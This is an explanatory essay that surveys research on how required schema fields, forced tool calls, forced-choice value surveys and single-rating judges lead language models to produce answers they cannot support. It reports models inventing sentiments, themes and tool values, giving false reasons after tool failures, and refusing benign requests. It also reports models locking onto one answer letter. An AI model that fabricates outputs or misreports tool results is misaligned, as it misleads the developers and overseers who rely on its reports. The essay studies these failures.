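Developers are responsible for giving the model a way to report that no value fits. OpenAI lets required fields accept null and advises developers to say in the prompt what the model should return if the input doesn't fit the schema, such as empty values or a particular sentence. Anthropic lets developers make fields optional or nullable, but limits each request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null, because these make the grammar much larger. To simplify a schema, it recommends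 making fields required where possible and having Claude fill in a default if a reasonable one always exists. This works for a temperature unit, but if a developer did the same with "sentiment", the model would have no way to report that the evidence is missing.

Both companies let a model break the schema when it refuses a request for safety reasons, but a post with hidden replies raises no safety issue, so the developer cannot count on a refusal.

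### The PhantomFill experiment

Usman asked thirteen models the same unanswerable question about 40 such posts and varied only the reply format. Nine of the models had open weights, which anyone can download, and ranged from 0.8 to 26 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models.

In the prose format, models answered in two to four sentences. One JSON format gave every field an escape option: "insufficient_evidence" for enums and null for text and lists. The other JSON format had no escape option and required a sentiment, a representative reaction and a list of themes with a minimum length. A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields contained concrete values, and another language model judged the prose.

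| Replies with invented content | Prose | JSON with escape option | JSON, required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
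| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on 40 replies, except for the two JSON results for Opus, which are based on 53.

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5. It invented an answer in one of 40 prose replies and never when the schema had an escape option, but it did so every time the fields were required. For instance, it would report that opinion was "mixed" and list three themes from replies it had not seen. Its prose replies show that it could detect that the evidence was missing.

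Usman repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets that gave details such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts, but said that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with the escape option, and something in every reply with required fields. It filled in the enum for the customer's mood all 20 times, for example with "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. But it never invented a quote from the customer. The quote field accepted any text, so the model wrote "no quote available" there. (The paper's abstract nonetheless says that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".)

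The list of complaints fell in between, with invented entries in 3 of 20 replies. This low count suggests that lists with a minimum length can leave room for a hedge, although Usman groups them with enums as fields that don't. If the items are free text, a model can meet the minimum with an entry saying that no complaints are available.

The low figures for two Claude models under required fields come mostly from refusals. Haiku wrote prose instead of JSON in all 40 replies about the posts, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. On the tickets, all three Claude models refused every time. When the ticket included the transcript, they and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so caution alone does not explain the refusals.

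Refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON will usually report an error if it gets a paragraph of prose instead. On the tickets, Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This also violates the schema, but a developer could write a program to recognise it.

In a smaller test with ten replies per model, Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment. With required fields, this made no difference to GPT-5.5 and three open models. It reduced Phi-4's invented answers from 100% to zero, but only because Phi-4 returned null in every field, even though null was not an option in the schema.

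Finally, Usman tested five of the open models with constrained decoding. Without an escape option, they invented answers 98% to 100% of the time, but this is weak evidence about the models because the software blocked nearly all other replies. The version with an escape option is more informative, and all five models still invented answers every time. In about 200 replies, they never used the escape option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, though they used it 12 times in a field for how controversial the post was.

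Usman concludes that the models could produce the escape value but did not use it when that meant giving no answer. The models may instead have treated the likes as a sign of approval and found no comparable sign of controversy. That could explain why they filled in the sentiment, but not why they made up themes and quotes.

### How much of the effect comes from the format

If a model invents an answer only when the schema has no option such as "unknown", the format is probably responsible. If it also invents answers in prose, where it could write "I don't know", the problem is ordinary fabrication.

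Most of the open models belong in the second group. Eight of the nine open models invented answers in at least 82% of their prose replies, and the average for all nine was 91%, so required fields could raise it by at most nine points. These models also made little use of the escape option, but Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of replies, so the paper's claim that all nine ignore it is too strong.

The evidence that format has a large effect therefore comes mainly from GPT-5.5, with some support from Gemma 4 e4B, which rose from 65% to 100%. Opus rose from 0% to 13% (7 of 53 replies). Haiku invented less under the required schema than in prose because it refused, and Sonnet also invented slightly less.

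Sonnet's behavior also depended heavily on the subject. With required fields, it invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of replies but never the words of a customer. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage models from attributing invented words to a particular person. Usman also attributes the large differences in behavior among the three Claude models to training rather than size. That is plausible, but the study has no information about how Anthropic trained them.

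Usman also counts any statement about the crowd's or customer's mood as invented. This is debatable, because likes are weak evidence of approval and three earlier contacts are weak evidence of frustration. A model that guesses "frustrated" may only lean toward that belief, but the enum makes the guess look like a firm conclusion. Overstating an inference in this way is a milder fault than making up a quote.

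The study has other limits. Usman is an independent researcher who generated the posts and tickets from templates. The model that judged the prose agreed with a second judge 93% of the time (kappa 0.61). That is enough to trust a jump from 2% to 100%, but not small differences.

Usman also reached the four commercial models through coding tools, which may have added hidden instructions. Usman argues that any such instructions would have made the effect look smaller, but they could just as well have made it look larger by telling the model to follow formats closely. Usman also did not test any of the commercial models with its vendor's own constrained decoding, which many developers would use.

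No replication appears to have been published, and the models tested are no longer the newest. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects in its guide, and Anthropic uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples. Usman has released the program that generates the posts and tickets, so the experiment would be easy to repeat with current models. For now, it shows that a required field can make a model produce a statement it would not produce in prose, but not how common this is among current models.

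### Missing arguments and missing functions

Tool calls can also have required fields. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather function that requires a location. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude may call the function with "New York, NY". According to Anthropic, Opus models are much more likely to recognize that the location is missing and ask for it, while Sonnet models may guess.

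Here the model can usually write to the user instead of calling the function, but developers can remove that option by forcing a call. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the software then starts the model's reply with the tool call, so the model cannot write any prose first, even if the prompt asks for it. When the call is forced, a required location field constrains the model in much the same way as a required enum.

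In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that were free to reply in prose, using conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model carries out a user's requests over several turns. In 200 conversations, the benchmark leaves out a required argument at first, so the model should ask for it. In another 200, it temporarily removes a function the model needs, so the model should say it cannot do the task. Zhao and colleagues counted how many conversations contained the right kind of reply at least once.

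| Model | Asked when an argument was missing | Refused when a function was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 40.0% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5% | 0% |

Most general-purpose open models asked far more often than they refused, though GPT-5.4 did the opposite. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking is close to ordinary conversation, while refusing goes against training that rewards function calls. Refusing may also require a harder judgement, because a model can notice an empty argument by looking at one function but must rule out every available function before it refuses, much as it must reject every other option to choose "none of the above".

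The difference may be smaller than reported, because Zhao and colleagues identified questions and refusals by typical phrases anywhere in the conversation. A polite "Would you like me to do anything else?" might therefore count as asking. They checked 200 cases by hand and recounted seven model families turn by turn, and the overall pattern held.

Models trained specifically for tool calls did worst. xLAM-2-70B refused in only 17% of the conversations with a missing function, yet it had the highest overall accuracy of any open model, 77.5%. The benchmark doesn't grade the turn where something is missing, and it supplies the missing piece on the next turn. In one example, a model made up the access token "my_token" and still passed. In real use, a booking might go through with invented details before the user gets a second turn.

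Human raters checked cases where xLAM-2-8B failed to refuse and found that it had called the removed function in 92.3% of them. Anthropic's strict mode restricts function names as well as arguments, so it would block such a call. The model might then pick an available function that does the wrong thing.

These tests cover arguments for which the model has no information. Users also give partial information, such as "the weather in Portland", which leaves Oregon and Maine as likely candidates. If the model picks Oregon, its answer hides a disjunctive belief that the user means one or the other. It would be better to reply "Oregon or Maine?", which also shows the user how far the model has narrowed down the location.

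### Values invented after a tool fails

A tool may also return a useless result even when the model calls it correctly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only by looking something up, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced it to call the right tool and made the tool fail in one of eight ways. The model then replied in free text, so no required field prevented it from reporting the failure.

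With a typical prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the value from the tool, 14.1% of its replies were dishonest. Nearly all of these gave a value that the tool's result could not support, either one the model had invented or corrupted text that it passed on as the answer. In one reply, the model instead gave a false reason for not answering.

The model never did this when the tool returned an error message. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of replies were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% for empty results. The model could evidently report a failure, but it often did not recognise one when the tool returned no error message.

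Sethi and colleagues found a required field that made a model more honest, although *PhantomFill* might suggest that such fields do the reverse. They told the model to begin each reply with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", which reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. On the 688 questions in the comparison, 92 replies improved and one got worse. When they instead replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value with an instruction to verify it, the rate fell only to 4.5%.

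The status line is a required enum, but one of its two values lets the model report that it has no answer. The status line may not explain all of the improvement, because the added text also listed the kinds of result that count as failures. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. Sethi and colleagues would have to repeat the test with working tools to find out how often the status line makes a model reject good data.

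Partial results seem especially risky. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), models invented values in 35.2% of cases when a tool returned incomplete data, but in 16.0% when it returned a denial. For DeepSeek, the rates were 25% and 0%. Both responses had the same structure, so format can't explain the difference. Models may fill in missing values by analogy with the data they have, which they can't do when a denial provides no data.

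### What null can mean

A model can use null to leave a field empty, but the output may not show why the field is empty. For example, null in the field for a representative reaction to a post could mean that the post has no replies to quote, or that it has 870 hidden replies and the reaction is unknown.

"There is none" is a claim, like "none of the above", and a single reply would make it false. "Unknown" is an escape option. The difference can matter a great deal in a medical record, where null under "allergies" could mean the patient has none or nobody asked.

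In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell these cases apart. One example asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the complete index for the conference, the answer is no, which they label "Certified-Negative". If it contains only the top 20 search results, or only main-track papers, the answer is "Unknown".

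In general, let S(q) be everything the question asks about and S(E) everything the evidence covers. When the evidence contains no match, a "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E),

meaning that everything the question asks about falls within what the evidence covers. The index of the main track is complete, but it fails this condition because the question asks about all tracks.

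Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of cases with the same question and facts. Only the description of the evidence's coverage differed, making the right answer "Certified-Negative" in one case and "Unknown" in the other. A model that guessed at random between these two answers would get both cases right in 25% of pairs.

| Model | "No" when the answer was unknown | "Unknown" when the answer was no | Both cases right |
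|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

All three models answered no too readily. When Min and colleagues explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both cases right in 68% to 80% of pairs. But when only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete, they correctly answered "Unknown" just 7% to 22% of the time. They had similar trouble with real conference proceedings, where Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same instructions, answered "Unknown" for only 27.8% of incomplete lists of titles.

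Separate values for "none" and "unknown" would therefore remove the ambiguity from the schema, but a model could still pick the wrong one. Min and colleagues also tried a schema with separate fields for what the question covers, what the evidence covers and the verdict. Compared with the same rule without the extra fields, this schema raised the share of pairs in which the model got both cases right from 60.0% to 66.1% for Qwen and from 67.1% to 75.8% for Haiku, but lowered it from 50.5% to 42.6% for Gemma.

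The extra fields also showed that when a model's verdict was wrong, its earliest mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered. A developer who already knows that a list is incomplete could have the software fill in that field, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

### Schemas that can express more

The post's sentiment field can be extended to express each of these states. Let "positive" mean that all the replies are favorable, "negative" that all are hostile and "mixed" that there are some of each. If the post shows one hostile reply and hides the other 869, a reader can rule out "positive" but cannot choose between "negative" and "mixed". A suitable schema would allow this output:

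```
{
  "evidence": "1 of 870 replies visible",
  "status": "narrowed",
  "possible": ["negative", "mixed"]
}
```

A program could use this to send the post to a moderator who handles hostile replies, even though the exact sentiment is still undecided. The table lists ways to express other states and the drawbacks of each for the developer.

| What the model believes | Way to express it | Main cost |
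|---|---|---|
| It has no evidence | "insufficient_evidence" in the enum | Some models ignore it, and the program needs a rule for it |
| There is nothing to report | A separate value, "none_exist" | The model must judge whether the evidence is complete |
| Some values are wrong | A list of values ruled out | An empty list may mean that the model skipped the check |
| One of several values is right | A list of values still possible | The program must be able to act on more than one value |
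| One value is likelier than the rest | A probability for each value | Replies are longer, and someone must check the probabilities |
| Any value will do | "no_preference" in the enum | Models may confuse it with a lack of evidence |

Extra fields can contradict each other. For example, a model might set the status to "known" and then list two possible values. Verma points out that JSON schemas cannot express some checks across fields, so constrained decoding cannot enforce them, and the developer's software has to check the reply afterwards.

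The order of the fields may also matter. OpenAI's models produce fields in the order of the schema, so a developer can put the status first and have the model decide whether it has enough evidence before it answers. Anthropic's software moves optional fields to the end, so the developer must mark the status field as required for it to come first. Sethi and colleagues also put their status line before the answer, but did not test whether the line would work as well after the answer.

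Another design lets the model choose between two forms for the whole reply. In an April 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported garbage in a required email field. Another user suggested one form for the data and another, such as "insufficient_info", for cases where the data is missing. The developer then doesn't have to make every field nullable, and the choice would use up only one of the 16 fields with more than one type that Anthropic allows. OpenAI does not accept such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put it inside a field. However, a record with nine good values and one missing value may end up in the form for missing data, which would lose the nine good values. An "insufficient_evidence" value in each enum avoids this and adds no new types.

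Software can also check some values against their source. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026), a writing tool, uses GPT-5.6 to generate questions about a student's essay. The schema requires each question but allows the accompanying excerpt to be null, and the server drops any excerpt that does not appear word for word in the essay. Such a check would catch an invented customer quote but not an invented "mixed", because that word need not appear in the replies it describes.

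*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a similar limit. Its monitor checked for values that were absent from the tools' results or did not match a fresh calculation, and prompted the model to revise them. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when a tool returned partial data.

Developers who add an escape option should test it on inputs with and without the evidence, since a model that always uses the option is no more helpful than one that never does. In *PhantomFill*, the option worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus but not for the small models that developers often choose to save money. With those models, it may be safer not to ask the question when the evidence is missing. For the post with 870 hidden replies, a line of code can count the visible replies and skip the model if there are none.

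## Surveys of model values with and without a neutral answer

Software can count the visible replies to a post before it asks a model about them, but a question about values gives it nothing to count. People who are asked whether their country should import more grain can only consult their own views, and some of them have none. Surveys also don't penalize guessing, unlike some exams. Opinion researchers have therefore studied for decades how results change when respondents may say "don't know" or choose a middle position.

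### What pollsters found

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave different versions of the same question to random parts of national samples, and described the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). One question concerned the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill almost nobody had heard of. About three in ten people gave an opinion when asked the standard question, but only about one in ten did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The standard wording had apparently led most of those who answered to give opinions they didn't already hold.

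On more familiar issues, adding an explicit "don't know" option typically drew about a fifth of respondents away from the other answers, and adding a middle position drew away 10% to 20%. The balance between the sides usually stayed about the same among respondents who still took one.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave reasons to distrust "no opinion" options too. In a 1991 paper, he argued that answering a survey question properly takes work, and that tired or uninterested people may settle for any acceptable reply, such as "no opinion". In 2002, he and his colleagues reported on nine experiments in household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education, put in little effort, or reached the question late in the interview. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if the people who would have chosen it were inventing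 answers instead.

A midpoint also differs from an option not to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research on human respondents in which middle categories added ambiguity instead of measuring neutrality.

A language model may choose a neutral answer because its developers trained it to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, rather than out of boredom, as a person might. Its neutral answer may therefore avoid the question instead of expressing a neutral view. If the survey offers no neutral option, the model may choose an answer that doesn't reflect any view it holds.

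### From forced choices to the price of a life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to study what models value. Their prompt described two states of the world, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The main experiments covered 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and 23 models. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and then looked for a set of utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

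P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. Equal averages give 50%.

To compare lives, they varied both the country and the number of people. They then fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, a measures how much the number matters and b depends on the country. From these curves they calculated exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

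That rate sounds like a strong conviction, but it may not be one. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth M American lives when

M = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a).

For M to be 10, the difference in utility between the countries must be 2.3a, which is also the difference between saving ten people and saving one from the same country. The exchange rate therefore compares the effect of nationality with the effect of numbers, but gives little information about how strong either effect is. Suppose a model picks ten people over one from the same country only 59% of the time. If its exchange rate is ten to one and the spreads are equal, it also picks one Japanese person over one American 59% of the time. A model that always picked the larger of two groups from the same country could have the same exchange rate only if it almost always picked the Japanese person too.

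GPT-4o's choices were clearly not random overall. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. But GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, so most pairs must have been easy for it. The 92.0% figure is therefore weak evidence about close comparisons, where the lack of a neutral answer matters.

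The prompt is also ambiguous. The question is which state of the world the model would prefer, so a model might treat the options as two pieces of news to compare rather than as a decision about whom to rescue. Mazeika and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that each model may assume a different starting state of the world.

### What happened when GPT-4o could be neutral

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o had ranked countries because it had no way to call them equal. They asked it to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using every pair of 11 countries in both orders, with three repeats, for 330 replies per format. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, some countries came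 out ahead of others.

This result shows that the ranking depended on the format, but Khan and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment. They averaged the ratings for each country and did not calculate exchange rates. Their prompts also always compared one life with one life, so "no preference" is the natural reply for anyone who values lives equally. Because ln 1 is 0, these comparisons test only the difference in b.

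The ranking on the four-point scale may reflect a weak tendency in GPT-4o to favor some countries, or it may be due to chance, since each country's score came from only 60 replies. A habit of favoring the first option cannot have produced the ranking, because the researchers used both orders and the habit would cancel out.

Mazeika and colleagues had already written that the model might deny such a preference "if asked outright". On their view, the midpoint is GPT-4o's self-report, and the forced choices reveal its values. Khan and colleagues conclude that such replies are largely constructed in response to the format. If so, the midpoint is too. In their other experiments, reversing the order of a survey's answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

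The conference version of *Utility Engineering* repeats that models deny ranking lives in direct queries. It does not cite Khan and colleagues.

### Indifference or a fixed letter

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when there is no neutral answer, models express indifference by always picking the same letter. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts "always A" as choosing each option 50% of the time, which is how their statistical model represents indifference.

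The car example is persuasive because the model's fixed letter appears between two clear preferences, where a person would also find the choice hard. The researchers also found that, across many models, averaging over orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices. This is weaker evidence, because averaging would also help if the letter were a meaningless default that the model used whenever it barely processed the options.

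Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied that possibility, which they call position lock. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and collected 40 replies per dilemma, half in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, regardless of the order. It therefore chose each option exactly half the time, as would a model that weighed the two and found them equal.

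Researchers often summarise such replies with an index of how one-sided the choices are:

index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of replies that choose a particular option. The index is 1 if a model always makes the same choice on each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly. Won and colleagues measured it for three models in different settings, and also counted how often a model's most common letter stayed the same when the options changed places.

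| Model and setting | Same letter in both orders | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, command-line tool | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, command-line tool | 50% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct access | 28% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning enabled | 17% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, limited client | 100% | 0.06 |
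| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.63 |

An auditor who used only the first setting for each model would have reported that DeepSeek had almost no preferences and that Opus had mild ones. In other settings, both models usually chose based on the options' content.

A model that tossed a fair coin for every reply would still have the same most common letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas. DeepSeek's 100% and Opus's 61% are clearly higher, but Sonnet's 50% could be chance. It is also uncertain how much reasoning affected Opus's index. The index rose when the researchers stopped using the command-line tool, before they enabled reasoning, and even with reasoning enabled, Opus reasoned before only 17.6% of its replies.

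Won and colleagues don't treat the reasoning results as the models' true values, and reasoning about a close choice may itself create a preference. But the results show that a 50% average is poor evidence of indifference. The two papers' tests could also be combined. If a model repeats the same letter only when the options are close, as GPT-4o did with the car, indifference is a good explanation. If it still answers "B" when one option is obviously better, it is probably not comparing them.

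The access setting also affected whether the model chose an answer. With direct access, Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 replies. One reason it gave was that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. Through the command-line tool, it chose all 720 times, so a researcher who used only the tool would not have seen these objections. In a separate run, a system prompt like those that developers write for AI agents reduced its refusals from 85 to none.

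### Neutral answers in 24 models

*Mind the Gap* examined neutrality on a larger scale, with 24 models and 16 values such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity. It measured stated preferences by asking in the abstract which of two values should generally take priority, and revealed preferences with 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values. Each set of answers gave a ranking of the 16 values, and the researchers compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is around 0 for unrelated rankings.

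In *Mind the Gap*, the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's answers to abstract questions and its answers to dilemmas was about 0.2 when both forced a choice. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal" and "it depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7, and it rose for most other models too. When the dilemmas allowed those replies as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

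Models often chose the neutral replies. On the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The forced version had recorded all of these answers as a preference for one value.

The improvement to 0.7 is evidence that the forced choices in the dilemmas are not arbitrary, since arbitrary choices would not match the values a model put first when it could stay neutral. Among the 16 models with a general capability score, more capable models tended to have closer matches in this mixed format (a rank correlation of 0.58), but not in the fully forced format.

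The fall to zero is harder to interpret, because the researchers dropped every neutral answer before they ranked the values. Each value appears in 150 abstract questions. Suppose privacy wins one of its questions and the model answers neutrally on the other 149, while truthfulness wins 90, loses 10 and gets 50 neutral answers. Privacy ranks higher, with a win rate of 100% against 90%. If neutral answers counted as half a win, privacy would score 50.3% and truthfulness 76.7%, and the order would be reversed.

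Dropping neutral answers also leaves little data when they are common. If a model gives a neutral answer to 95% of the abstract questions, each value's rank depends on the seven or eight answers that remain. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, the ranking from the dilemmas still used all 3,000 dilemmas. When both allow them, each ranking could depend on only a few answers, and two unreliable rankings will rarely match even if the underlying values do.

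*Mind the Gap* calls the correlation unreliable in this case. A simple check would be to randomly delete forced answers to the dilemmas until as many were missing as in the neutral version. If the correlation fell just as far, the loss of data would be enough to explain the drop.

The paper drops neutral answers because they would create too many ties, and it cites Krosnick (1991) in support. But Krosnick argued that some people who have an opinion choose "no opinion" to save effort. If models do something similar, some of the dropped answers hide preferences that the ranking should have counted.

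Wachter and colleagues keep this information by analyzing the answers in two stages. They let models respond freely to 105 political statements, and another model sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The first stage estimates how likely a model is to avoid a statement, and the second estimates which way it leans when it does answer. They found off-the-shelf models often avoided taking a position where other studies had reported a political bias. The second stage cannot show which way a model would lean if it answered the statements it avoids.

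### A weak tendency or a trained evasion

Forced choices can detect preferences too weak for anyone to mention, just as thousands of tosses can reveal that a coin lands heads 52% of the time. A weak preference can matter if a model screens thousands of job applications and many candidates are nearly tied. On this view, GPT-4o may answer "No preference" about nationality only because its developers trained it to.

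The opposing view is that a model with no preference still has to answer with a letter, so something else must determine its choice. That could be how often a country's name appears in the training data, or which name sounds more urgent next to the word "illness". These influences could produce a stable ranking of countries even if the model would never act on it. Therefore, neither a consistent result nor a neutral one is enough to settle the dispute.

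Unequal numbers would help to distinguish the explanations. Suppose researchers asked GPT-4o whether to save two Americans or one Japanese person, and allowed it to answer "no preference". If it values lives equally, it should save the two Americans. If it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should save the Japanese person. If it has learned to avoid comparing nationalities, it should answer "no preference", probably even if there were a hundred Americans. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers but forced a choice, and Khan and colleagues, who allowed a neutral answer, only asked about choices between one person and another.

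In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a related test on other kinds of outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Improving an outcome should never make a model choose it less often against the same alternative. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of the comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

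These results are less damning than they look, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips occur independently, a pass rate of 41.3% means that about 86% of the steps between versions did not dip. But models probably prefer a clearly better outcome much more strongly than they prefer one country's patients over another's. If a model gets the clear cases wrong, there is little reason to trust its fine ranking of patients by country. The test left out outcomes that could only vary in quantity, so it doesn't directly cover the number of lives saved.

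Behavior outside the survey would be stronger evidence, but the existing results are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models' survey values had a correlation of less than 0.3 with their behavior in a donation task. In *GYROval*'s own forced-choice test of cultural values, 20 models ranked in a similar order across topics and roles, and the 11 also tested in Russian ranked similarly in both languages, although some scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale. Forced choices may therefore be better for ranking models than for measuring how far each one leans.

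Researchers could also test the survey formats on models whose preferences they know. Wachter and colleagues trained some models to be liberal and others to be conservative to calibrate their measure. The next step would be to train a model first to favor one country's patients in its decisions, then to answer "no preference" when asked directly. A second model would get only the neutrality training. A format that finds hidden preferences well should detect one in the first model and none in the second.

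### "Equal" and "it depends"

Even a sincere neutral answer can mean different things. If a model rates two rescues as exactly equal, any small improvement to one should make the model choose it. For example, a model that rates saving five patients in one hospital as equal to saving five in another should choose the first hospital if a sixth patient could also be saved there.

A model that answers "it depends" may stay undecided even if one option improves slightly. It may need to know how ill the patients are, and adding one more patient doesn't provide that information. Or it may consider two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, too different to weigh against each other, so a slight gain in privacy doesn't settle the choice. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's preferences may be incomplete in this way. But if an undecided model splits its forced choices evenly, their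 method assigns both outcomes the same utility, as if the model valued them equally.

*Mind the Gap* offered "equal" and "it depends" as separate answers. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, while Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "it depends". The study combined the two answers into one neutrality rate and excluded both from the rankings. The "it depends" option also covered "I cannot decide", so it did not distinguish a model that lacked a fact from one that had every fact and still could not choose. A follow-up question that supplied the missing details could distinguish them. For example, a model that answered "it depends" because it didn't know how ill the patients were should be able to choose once it is told.

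## Judges, honesty tests and internal probes in oversight

People who oversee models often have to act on a doubtful answer, whereas a researcher who gets one in a value survey can publish it with a caveat. A company may block a reply because a second model rated it toxic, or hold back a new model because it seemed to lie in a test. The tools behind such decisions also force choices, sometimes on the model being inspected and sometimes on the person or model inspecting it.

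### Judges that must pick one rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use one language model to judge another's replies. They might ask the judge whether each reply is toxic, yes or no. To choose a judge, they usually have people rate a sample of the replies, then pick the model that agrees with those ratings most often.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this procedure can select the wrong judge when more than one rating is reasonable. They call all the ratings that a rater finds reasonable the rater's response set. If a rater is asked whether a sarcastic reply is toxic, either answer may seem reasonable depending on how strictly they read the word, so their response set is {yes, no}. A rater who finds the reply plainly harmless has the response set {no}. If the form allows only one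 answer, both may tick "no".

Raters with the same response set can also give opposite answers. Suppose Ana and Ben both find "yes" and "no" reasonable. Ana gives people the benefit of the doubt and answers "no", while Ben prefers to be safe and answers "yes". They hold the same view of the reply, but anyone who compares their forms will record a disagreement.

Guerdan and colleagues describe forced ratings as response sets passed through a matrix of tie-breaking habits. If t is the share of torn raters who answer "yes", the matrix F is:

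| | {yes} | {no} | {yes, no} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" | 1 | 0 | t |
| Answers "no" | 0 | 1 | 1 − t |

Let θ list the shares of raters with each response set. The shares of forced answers are then Fθ, so that

P(yes) = θ_yes + t · θ_both.

The full model has another matrix for mistakes, such as lapses of attention.

The same forced ratings can come from different response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable). Suppose 30% of raters call a reply toxic when they have to answer "yes" or "no". In one case, 30% find only "yes" reasonable and 70% find only "no" reasonable. In another, 60% find both answers reasonable and split evenly when they have to choose, while 40% find only "no" reasonable. A company that wants to block every reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should allow this one in the first case and block it in the second, but it can't determine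 which case it is from the forced ratings alone.

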